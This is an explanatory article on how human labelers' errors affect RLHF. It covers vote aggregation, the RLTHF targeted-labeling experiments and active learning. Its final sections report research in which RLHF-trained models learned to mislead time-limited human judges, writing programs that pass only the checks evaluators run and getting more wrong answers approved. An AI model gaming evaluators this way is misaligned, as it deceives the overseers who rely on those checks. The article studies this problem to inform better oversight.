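# When human labelers know no more than the models they correct

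## How people's judgments train models, and how their errors behave

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies turn it into a usable assistant partly by paying people, called labelers, to judge, compare, correct or write answers. Labelers also help test models, because someone must decide which answer is correct (the reference label) before a model can be scored. Both uses assume that the labeler can tell a better answer from a worse one. That assumption has become less reliable as models have improved. It is even less reliable when developers save money by asking people only about the items that are hardest for machines, as they increasingly do. On those items, a non-expert, meaning a labeler without professional or graduate-level training in the subject, may know no more than the model.

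### From a label to a trained model

Developers usually train models in three stages, following the pattern that OpenAI's InstructGPT set in 2022. In the first stage, people write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Lambert (2025) illustrates the need for this in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He gave a raw model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A fully trained model gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

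Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. So in the next stage, a labeler reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The developer uses many such pairs to fit a reward model, typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score.

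The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from its starting version. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Scores and labels are usually tied together by a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

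P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers Ramaphosa. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had assigned to it, so the less probable a label was, the more it changes the scores. If the right answer's score is 1 higher, a correct label has a penalty of 0.31 and pushes the scores slightly further apart, while a mistaken label has a penalty of 1.31 and pulls them together nearly three times as hard. A stray mistake among many correct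 labels still does little harm. If many people judge the same pair, the difference in scores settles where the model's predicted probabilities match their split. The right answer ends up 0.85 ahead when 70% of them choose it, but 0.41 behind when only 40% do. In the second case, since no step checks the answers against the facts, reinforcement learning then steers the language model towards the wrong answer.

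Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer in a preference label is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown. He describes how the human part of the work has shrunk. Stronger models now write most demonstrations, and machines can check final answers for much of mathematics and programming. Preference labels now come from a mix of people and models, but the leading companies don't disclose the proportions. Lambert says people remain essential for establishing reference answers and for work at the edge of what models can do, though labelers are also most likely to lack the necessary knowledge at that edge.

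### What a label is supposed to tell the developer

A label can be wrong only if the question it answers has a correct answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that a labeler's judgment can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, labelers stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would, so the designers may overrule them at will. InstructGPT's developers openly worked this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants for agreement with their own rankings. Coyne thinks this suits a question such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, which has no factual answer and which the company has a fair claim to decide. Under authority, labelers have a say because they are a representative sample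 of the public, acting as a kind of small legislature. His example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He grants that who won is a factual question, but argues that the decision to refuse still calls for democratic input.

When a label is treated as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to believe something. That may be something about a community's standards, such as whether people find it offensive when a model repeats the coarse words of a popular song, or a plain fact, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine.

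Labelers' ignorance does most of its harm on factual questions. Someone who knows no pharmacology can still judge an answer's tone, and members of the public need no expertise to represent public opinion. But that person's judgment of whether a dose is correct is worth nothing as evidence, however conscientious they are. Coyne therefore recommends choosing labelers for their expertise when the question is factual, and says that developers may exclude people who lack it.

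Real labeling tasks seldom separate these roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves a labeler unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own knowledge. Coyne notes that helpfulness alone breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A non-expert comparing two answers about a drug can assess the last three and may well use them as a proxy for correctness, and the resulting preference label looks like any other.

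For factual questions, Coyne is not very worried about treating agreement between labelers as a sign that they have found something real, or about reducing their votes to a single verdict. Both practices are standard, but whether either is safe depends on where the labelers' errors come from.

### Slips, guesses and misconceptions

A slip is a wrong label from someone who knew the right one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) attributes such errors to fatigue, boredom and haste, and notes that companies often pay by the item, which rewards cutting corners. A guess is a label from someone who does not know the answer; with two options, a pure guesser is right half the time. A misconception is a false belief that leads a labeler to give the same wrong answer confidently each time, and everyone else who shares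 the belief will give it too.

Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and false memories among the causes of bad labels, and warn that mistakes can be correlated across labelers. They consider carelessness fixable within RLHF, but call people's inability to evaluate difficult work a fundamental limit of the method. Their evidence for this limit includes a finding that people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

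*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) distinguishes slips from the mistakes people make before they have learned a category. Its experiments are based on the hypothesis that regular exposure to a category reduces the second kind of error. This is plausible for sorting work in which the same few categories recur, but exposure is much less likely to help with a specialist question that a labeler sees only once.

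Statisticians similarly distinguish random error, which varies in direction, from systematic error, which consistently leans one way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the error in a single label into the difficulty of the item, the labeler's stable tendencies, and noise that varies between sessions. Only the item's difficulty is common to everyone who judges it, so a widespread misconception would appear in that component. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) builds the distinction between shared and individual errors into its software, with one table of confusions for all labelers and a separate table for each. Developers have tried several remedies, including methods like this one that estimate how far to trust each labeler. The simplest remedy is to ask more people and count votes.

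### What five votes are worth

Take five labelers and a question with two possible answers. Each labeler is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that knowing one person has erred tells nothing about the others. The majority is right when three, four or all five are right, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Each labeler is right | Majority of 5, independent errors | Majority of 25, independent errors | Majority of 5 who always err together |
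|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 40% |

The 70% row describes people who mostly know the subject and sometimes slip, and voting works very well for them. A majority of pure guessers is right 50% of the time, however many the developer hires. At 40%, people lean towards the wrong answer, so extra votes make the verdict worse. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that adding voters makes the majority more accurate if they judge independently and are each right more than half the time.

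The right-hand column drops the assumption of independence. If five labelers share one misconception, the first one's answer reveals the other four, and the developer pays five times for a single vote. A standard formula covers the cases between full independence and perfect correlation, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of AI models. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel has k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) effectively independent votes. Five judges are worth five votes at φ = 0, about two at φ = 0.39, and one at φ = 1.

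Kohli measured that value, 0.39, among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their nine votes amounted to 2.18 effective votes. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel, in which the votes of ten AI judges amounted to 3.51 effective votes.

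People did better in Kohli's data, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 human labelers as the correct answer, so any misconception that most of them held would have counted as the truth. The estimate also comes from drawing labels out of pooled totals rather than following individuals, and the sentence task requires no specialist knowledge. On a question of medicine or law, non-experts' errors may coincide more often, and the number could be a good deal lower.

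An average accuracy figure does not show whether labelers make independent errors or shared ones. Suppose the members of one team are each right 70% of the time on every item, independently, while the members of a second team all know the same 70% of the items and hold the same false belief about each of the rest. Every individual scores 70%, but the majority vote reaches 84% in the first team and stays at 70% in the second. The first team is unanimous on only 17% of items and the second on all of them, so a manager who judged quality by agreement would keep the team with the less accurate majority vote. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly warns social scientists that labeling errors can bias their results even where accuracy and agreement are high.

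The rule of thumb in Lambert's book that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is the reverse, fits labelers who know their subject. Non-experts labeling specialist material can introduce bias as well as noise. The model may share their errors, because it learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up the same false beliefs there. When the labeler and the model agree on a wrong answer, nothing marks the item as doubtful.

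### Hard for whom?

Any plan to spend human effort on "hard" items needs a definition of "hard". An item may be hard for the model, hard for the labeler, or hard because no agreed answer exists.

The problems that are hard for people overlap only loosely with those that are hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B did worse on the items that people missed, solving 17.8% of those that all three human judgments got wrong and 46.8% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers reviewed these items by hand and found no single cause. Using those human judgments to correct GPT-5.6 Sol would mostly have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

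The mismatch can also favor people. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on quiz questions graded from beginner to expert. The people did gradually worse as the grade rose. On topics unfamiliar to the models, the models stayed near chance at every grade, so an ordinary labeler could easily have corrected them on the beginner questions. A developer also can't simply ask a model which items people will find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale and matched one another better than they matched the difficulty students actually experienced. Larger models were not reliably better.

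Expertise may not help where no agreed answer exists. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two preference datasets and traced the disputes to sensible causes, such as how long an answer should be, personal taste, and whether a model was right to refuse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and preserving disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. Votes alone do not distinguish the two kinds. If labelers split three to two over a pair of poems and also over a pair of drug doses, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the same score difference, 0.41, to both, even though a pharmacist can settle only the question about the doses.

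## Sending only the hardest comparisons to people: the RLTHF experiments

Paying people to judge every pair of answers is expensive, and a language model that judges them all passes on its own mistakes. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, had a language model label every pair and people re-label only those it probably got wrong. They reported that people needed to label only 6–7% of the pairs to match a fully human-labeled dataset.

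RLTHF was designed with a company in mind that wants a model adapted to its own documents. Privacy rules may stop the supplier from reading all of those documents, so the company's own specialists have to do the labeling. The labelers would then be experts, but the method selects pairs by how hard they are for the model and has no step for checking whether the labeler knows the answer.

### How the method picks pairs

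The language model first receives a description of the task, the customer's criteria and, optionally, some worked examples. It then chooses the better answer in every pair. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o or the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and deliberately didn't polish the instructions. They then trained a reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, on the language model's labels.

For each pair they then calculated a reward gap, the score of the answer the machine chose minus the score of the answer it rejected. The gap can be negative even though the reward model was trained on these labels, because the model mostly learns patterns that recur across thousands of pairs, and a label that contradicts a strong pattern has little effect. Suppose GPT-4o usually chose the more accurate of two summaries but occasionally chose the less accurate one. The reward model would learn to score accuracy highly, and the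 gap for those occasional pairs would be negative. A gap near zero means the reward model found no strong pattern in the pair.

The researchers sorted the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and looked for two points where the slope of the resulting curve changes sharply. The "elbow" roughly marks the edge of the region where the machine's labels are mostly right, and the "knee" roughly marks the start of the region where they are least reliable. The "reflection point" is the elbow's gap with its sign reversed. To illustrate, the table uses invented gaps of 3 for the elbow and 0.5 for the knee.

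| Position in the ranking | Reward gap | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the elbow | Above 3 | The machine's label stays |
| Between elbow and knee | 3 to 0.5 | The label stays if the pair is far enough from the knee |
| Between knee and reflection point | 0.5 to −3 | People label a batch, starting at the reflection point |
| Beyond the reflection point | Below −3 | The program flips the label automatically |

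The researchers saw no need for a person to check the labels they flipped automatically, because a gap of −3 is as strong a sign that a label is wrong as a gap of 3 is that it is right.

The corrected labels go into a training set for a new reward model, which produces a new ranking, and the cycle repeats. A setting called amplification repeats each human label in the training set, four times by default, because a few thousand human labels would otherwise have little influence among tens of thousands of machine labels. Another setting, back-off, leaves out machine labels near the knee, where many are wrong. The researchers began with a back-off ratio of 60% and reduced it to 10% in later rounds as the labels became cleaner.

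To save more labor, they ran the cycle on a random quarter of the data and had people label 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labeled the whole dataset. They used two public datasets. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has 161,000 training pairs of chatbot replies, and people marked the more helpful or less harmful reply in each pair. TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of posts on the website Reddit. For HH-RLHF, one round takes about 1,600 human labels, and the reported 6% comes to about 9,700.

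This search can miss a mistake that the language model makes consistently. If the language model always chose the answer with an outdated drug dose, the reward model would learn to score outdated doses highly, and those pairs would fall well before the elbow. Xu and colleagues ask the customer to check some pairs from that region, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, and the check is meant only to detect a serious misunderstanding of the task.

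### What the method achieved

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. After people had supplied 6% of the labels, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on test pairs it had not trained on. On TL;DR, the corresponding figures were 78.8% and 88.0%, with people supplying 7% of the labels. Further reward models, each trained on a whole dataset after relabeling, reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

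Choosing the same number of pairs at random helped far less. Xu and colleagues report that targeting gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that random selection gained only one or two points. A gain of about that size is expected. If the machine has mislabeled a quarter of all pairs, correcting every error in a random 6% sample fixes only about 1.5% of the dataset.

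Targeted labeling produced a gain of 14.9 points on HH-RLHF, although people labeled only 6% of the pairs. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from pairs that no person judged, where the reward model applied what it had learned from the human labels. A wrong human label on a hard pair can affect other pairs in the same way.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, this time starting from GPT-4o mini's labels. After five rounds, the full method had raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without any human labels, accuracy ended at 75.7%. With human labels but neither amplification (giving those labels extra weight) nor back-off (removing doubtful machine labels around them), it ended at 75.8%, even though people had by then labeled a fifth of the working sample. On TL;DR, the full method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.7%, compared with 75.2% without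 human labels and 76.0% with human labels but neither amplification nor back-off. Human labels therefore added very little accuracy without those two steps. For amplification, eight copies of each human label worked less well than four.

Finally, Xu and colleagues used the labels to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference labels without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the trained model's answers with answers from the same model before this training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

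| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels, with people labeling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labeling on both datasets. The researchers attribute this to back-off, which they say removed some of the noise and bias in the human labels. The margins are modest, at 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

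### Where the "human" labels came from

When the method called for a human label, the program looked one up in the existing dataset, so no new person judged a pair in any of these experiments. The researchers had changed many of those labels beforehand, as they explain in an appendix. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the label of each pair where the model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The researchers treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment.

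Xu and colleagues attribute this to the many wrong labels in both datasets, which tend to fall in the same part of the ranking as the pairs that are hard for the machine. A method that selects hard pairs will therefore collect an unusual number of human mistakes and carry them into later rounds. (Exams built from questions that models fail collect wrong reference labels in much the same way.) The researchers think this penalizes the method unfairly, because the original labelers were overworked and people with far fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes.

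They also tested whether flipping improved the labels. On HH-RLHF, a model trained on the original labels won 51.0% of comparisons, and one trained on the flipped labels won 55.7%. On TL;DR, the figures were 59.4% and 60.2%. The difference on HH-RLHF is good evidence that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled, at least in the judgment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference on TL;DR could easily be due to chance.

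Even if flipping improved the labels, it changed what the experiment measured. Which human labels were kept depended on a reward model, so the final "human" labels were ones a reward model could reproduce, which probably made them easier for the next reward model to learn. Some flips may also have reversed unusual choices that people had good reasons to make, since many comparisons in HH-RLHF depend on taste or on how cautious a reply should be.

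The size of the correction also shows how the original labelers would have scored. They agreed with the final reference labels on 75% of HH-RLHF and 80% of TL;DR, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o. By the experiment's own standard, the people were barely more accurate than the model they were supposed to correct. If their mistakes cluster among the hard pairs, as Xu and colleagues say, they would have scored below 75% on the HH-RLHF pairs that the method selects. Training on all their original labels gave a win rate only 1.8 points higher than training on GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF, and 0.2 points higher on TL;DR.

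The experiment still shows that a developer who can get reliable answers on hard pairs can replace a hundred thousand labels with a few thousand in the right places. It doesn't measure how accurate a real labeler would be on those pairs, and that accuracy determines whether to send them to a person.

### When a person's label is worth having

Suppose the method selects 1,000 pairs on which the machine has 400 labels right, and people replace all of them. If the people are right 90% of the time, the number of right labels rises to 900, a gain of 500. At 60% the gain is 200, and at 40% it is zero. In general, replacing *n* labels changes the number of right ones by

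n × (h − m)

where *h* is the person's accuracy on those pairs and *m* is the machine's. The break-even point is h = m. Both numbers must come from the selected pairs, because a labeler who is right 85% of the time on ordinary pairs may be right much less often on these.

Because each comparison has only two possible answers, flipping a wrong label makes it right. If a machine labels 400 of 1,000 pairs correctly, flipping every label gives 600 correct ones without any human labeling. RLTHF flips labels this way beyond the reflection point.

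| Labelers' accuracy on the selected pairs | Right labels | Gain over the machine's labels | Gain over flipping them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | +500 | +300 |
| 60% | 600 | +200 | 0 |
| 50% (guessing) | 500 | +100 | −100 |
| 40% | 400 | 0 | −200 |

People who toss a coin seem to add 100 right labels, but they contribute no knowledge, and the gain appears only because the machine's labels were worse than chance on this selection. A developer who can tell that they are worse than chance can flip them and be right 60% of the time. A labeler then has to be right more often than that to be useful, and the gain must still cover the price of the label. Where the machine is right half the time, flipping gains nothing, and anyone who does better than guessing adds something.

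Amplification gives the labelers' mistakes more weight. The machine originally mislabeled 600 of these pairs, but back-off would have kept many of those labels out of training. Labelers who are right 60% of the time make 400 mistakes, and with four copies of each label, the training set contains 1,600 wrong entries and 2,400 right ones.

The harm from these mistakes depends on how they are distributed. If they are spread evenly across groups of similar pairs, right labels outnumber wrong ones three to two in each group, and the reward model still tends to favor the better response. Copying the labels doesn't change that ratio. But if all 400 mistakes concern one drug about which the labelers share a false belief, every human label on that drug is wrong, and amplification gives the belief four times its normal influence. The next reward model may learn the belief so well that correct machine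 labels on the same drug fall beyond the reflection point, where the program flips them automatically.

The break-even rule simplifies by treating all correct labels as equally useful. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) values a label by how much it would improve the model's classifications. The model's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to that improvement, because the model can be uncertain about a pair when both replies are equally good, and then even a perfect labeler's choice would not help it.

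### The all-knowing labeler in active learning

RLTHF belongs to a much older field called active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) illustrates the benefit with 400 points on a plane that belong to two overlapping groups. A program trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the rest correctly. When the program instead chose the 30 points, each time picking the one nearest its current dividing line, it reached 90%. In a more realistic task, separating posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy was 73% with 30 randomly chosen posts and 81% with 30 that the program chose.

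Researchers in this field call the labeler an "oracle", and the name fits their usual experiments, which hide the labels of an already labeled dataset and reveal each one when the program selects that item. Xu and colleagues did the same. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) list this setup's assumptions: the labeler is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and costs the same for every question. Settles calls the reliability of labels a "strong assumption" and points out that some items are difficult for both people and machines.

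The assumption had failed in practice long before that. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a 1992 attempt by Lang and Baum to train a program to recognize handwritten digits. The program generated images for people to label. These were typically blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, because labels for them would have settled the boundary between the two digits. People's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

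Angluin and colleagues responded with a mathematical model in which the labeler may answer "I don't know". In one version, the finished program may classify those items either way, because if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the program's choice doesn't matter. That rule is reasonable for a blurred digit but would be a bad one for drug doses, where a right answer exists whether or not the labeler knows it.

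Later theory allowed labelers to give wrong answers as well as decline to answer. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) studies a labeler who may do either, and builds on earlier work in which people decline more often the closer an item is to the boundary. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* considers a cheap labeler alongside a reliable one. The cheap labeler saves money if the two agree on a large enough share of the examples near the boundary. As with the break-even rule, the cheap labeler's accuracy on easy items doesn't matter.

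An "I don't know" button only helps if people use it when they should, and a labeler with a misconception has no reason to press it. *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise*, a 2023 survey, describes a scheme in which labelers may answer "unsure" and the method treats every other answer as correct, an assumption the survey calls very unrealistic.

### What happened when real people got the hard items

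Two older experiments measured how people perform on items selected by an active learning program. In the first, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005), two doctoral students in astrophysics marked the names of telescopes, objects and spectral features in research abstracts. The program prioritized sentences that two versions of its model labeled differently. The students also agreed with each other less on those sentences and took longer per word. Even so, the model reached a given level of performance with about 24,000 words of labeled text, compared with about 39,000 when sentences were selected at random. These labelers knew the subject, though, and most of their disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

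Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work*, compared two linguists, an expert and a non-expert. Both assigned grammatical tags to parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The expert spoke a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko, while the non-expert had never worked on it and relied on a dictionary. The program selected either random clauses or those for which its predictions were least certain, with or without showing its suggested tags. The table gives the share of each linguist's tags that matched an earlier reference analysis. It also shows how much the resulting model's errors fell compared with the usual practice of tagging texts in order without help, for the same working time.

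| Clauses chosen | Machine's suggestions | Expert's tags right | Non-expert's tags right | Fall in model errors, expert | Fall in model errors, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Hidden | 69.9% | 74.4% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Least certain | Hidden | 61.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| At random | Shown | 68.3% | 73.0% | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Least certain | Shown | 59.8% | 60.3% | 14.5% | 11.2% |

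Both linguists' accuracy fell to about 60% on the clauses that were hardest for the model. The expert's figures understate her knowledge. She had revised parts of the older analysis, and she used a new tag for Spanish loanwords on 8.65% of the items, all of which were counted as errors. The non-expert also spent twice as long on each item. In every condition, her labels produced a better model than his did for the same amount of working time.

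With the suggestions hidden, the uncertain clauses were worth labeling even at 60% accuracy. There were 69 possible tags, so a person who is right 60% of the time may be far more accurate than an unsure model. When there are only two possible answers, 60% accuracy is much closer to guessing.

Showing the suggestions hardly changed the expert's results, but it hurt the non-expert's on uncertain clauses, where the reduction in errors dropped from 19.2% to 11.2%. He would have done better with random clauses and no suggestions. Baldridge and Palmer point out that uncertain examples are easier to get wrong, especially for someone who trusts the program. The study had only one person at each level of expertise, so it can't separate the effects of expertise from those of personal habits. Still, it gives a reason to hide the machine's label from a non-expert correcting it, who may otherwise repeat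 the machine's mistakes.

The nearest recent counterpart to RLTHF with real labelers is an experiment at Google. According to a summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a language model labeled a large pool of examples, and human experts reviewed only the confusing ones near the boundary between two categories. Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from ordinary crowd workers, and the resulting model's agreement with experts improved by 55–65%. This strongly supports sending hard cases to people who can judge them. But Google changed both the labelers and the selection, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting, or how crowd workers would have labeled the same hard cases.

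Preference labeling is also difficult because many close pairs have no clear winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort by people and models to label preference pairs, reports that even trained labelers often struggled to say with confidence which answer was better. It also acknowledges that the labelers might not be experts in every kind of mathematics or programming problem. When the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as formatting.

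People are not very consistent in their own judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If they chose between two options independently each time, that would mean they picked the answer they prefer overall about 80% of the time. They were least consistent when they had called one answer only "slightly better", and the researchers left those pairs out of their later tests. RLTHF sends people many pairs with small reward gaps, and people probably find some of these hard to judge too.

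Leaving doubtful pairs out can work better than having people judge them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a test on HH-RLHF in which a very small model, OPT-125M, supplied the labels for training a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident gave a score of 67.7, compared with 65.9 for using its labels on every pair and 64.4 for using the original human labels. The scores depend on another reward model's ratings, which may favor machine-produced labels. Even so, discarding the hard pairs is a reasonable alternative for a developer who can't find labelers above the break-even point.

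## Readers and programmers judging answers against the clock

Labelers can also be unreliable because they have too little time. Someone who could find the right answer in half an hour may do little better than guess in three minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers under time limits, before and after the model went through RLHF. After RLHF, the model was right no more often, but people approved more of its answers and missed more of its mistakes. A re-examination in 2025 found serious faults in the reading half of the experiment, though the programming half has held up better.

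### The tasks, the people and their pay

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right option and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The reference labels came from three to five people per question who had worked without a time limit.

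The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, of which there were 34 on average. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the known right answer.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelance readers through Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to read the question, the text and the model's argument and decide which option was right. To judge the programs, the researchers hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. The students had ten minutes per program and could run each one on tests they wrote. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20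 programmers, and used a trial round to weed out people who agreed blindly with the model, cheated with ChatGPT or wrote careless tests.

Readers earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Students' pay also depended on how confident they said they were:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay for a pure guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3 |
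| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 |

A student who had no idea whether a program worked would therefore have earned the most by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

### What the models were rewarded for

The language models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers trained them in the usual stages, using an automatic reward as a substitute for human approval.

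They tried two reward models on the reading task. The "task-specific" one learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY texts. The "general" one learned from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

No large enough set of human judgments existed for the programs, so the researchers first watched how the students checked them. The students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, avoiding things like very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS, defined as those that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between students. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

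### Before and after training

The labelers judged answers from both versions of each model on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which version wrote each answer. No labeler saw the same question twice.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Labelers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
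| Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. To make the comparison in the last row fair, the researchers counted only questions that both versions got wrong.

The readers were poor judges from the start, with error rates above 40% when choosing between two options. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than a coin toss. A majority vote among several such readers would probably be even less accurate than a single reader.

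Laziness doesn't explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading setups, and for nine of the ten students. The evidence from the students is statistically weaker because there were only ten of them, and the p-value for their increase was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

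Labelers also became more confident in their mistakes. After RLHF, readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, while students more often approved wrong programs with 75% confidence. The pay rule makes the students' confidence hard to interpret, but the rule was the same for both versions of the model, so it doesn't easily explain the increase. Readers' pay didn't depend on their stated confidence. A developer who gave confident labels more weight would have given these mistakes more influence.

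Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers gained much less approval than those of the models trained on the stand-in rewards. Readers often chose "unsure", because training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument for it. The comparison suggests that most of the extra false approvals came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

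### How training finds what labelers don't check

A reward based on two simple tests treats a correct program and a program that passes only those two tests as equally good. Suppose that a model's first 100 programs include ten correct ones, 20 that pass both simple tests but fail harder ones, and 70 that fail a simple test. Training makes the first two groups more likely and the third less likely. If it removed the third group entirely and kept the ratio between the other two, the result would be:

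| Type of program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Wrong, but passes both simple tests | 20 | 67 |
| Wrong, and fails a simple test | 70 | 0 |

A labeler who relied on those two tests would have approved 20 of the 90 wrong programs before training, or 22%. After training, the labeler would approve all 67 wrong programs. In this invented example, the model becomes more accurate, but the labeler can't see any of its remaining mistakes. In the real experiment, correctness barely improved, so training mostly produced programs that were wrong in less visible ways.

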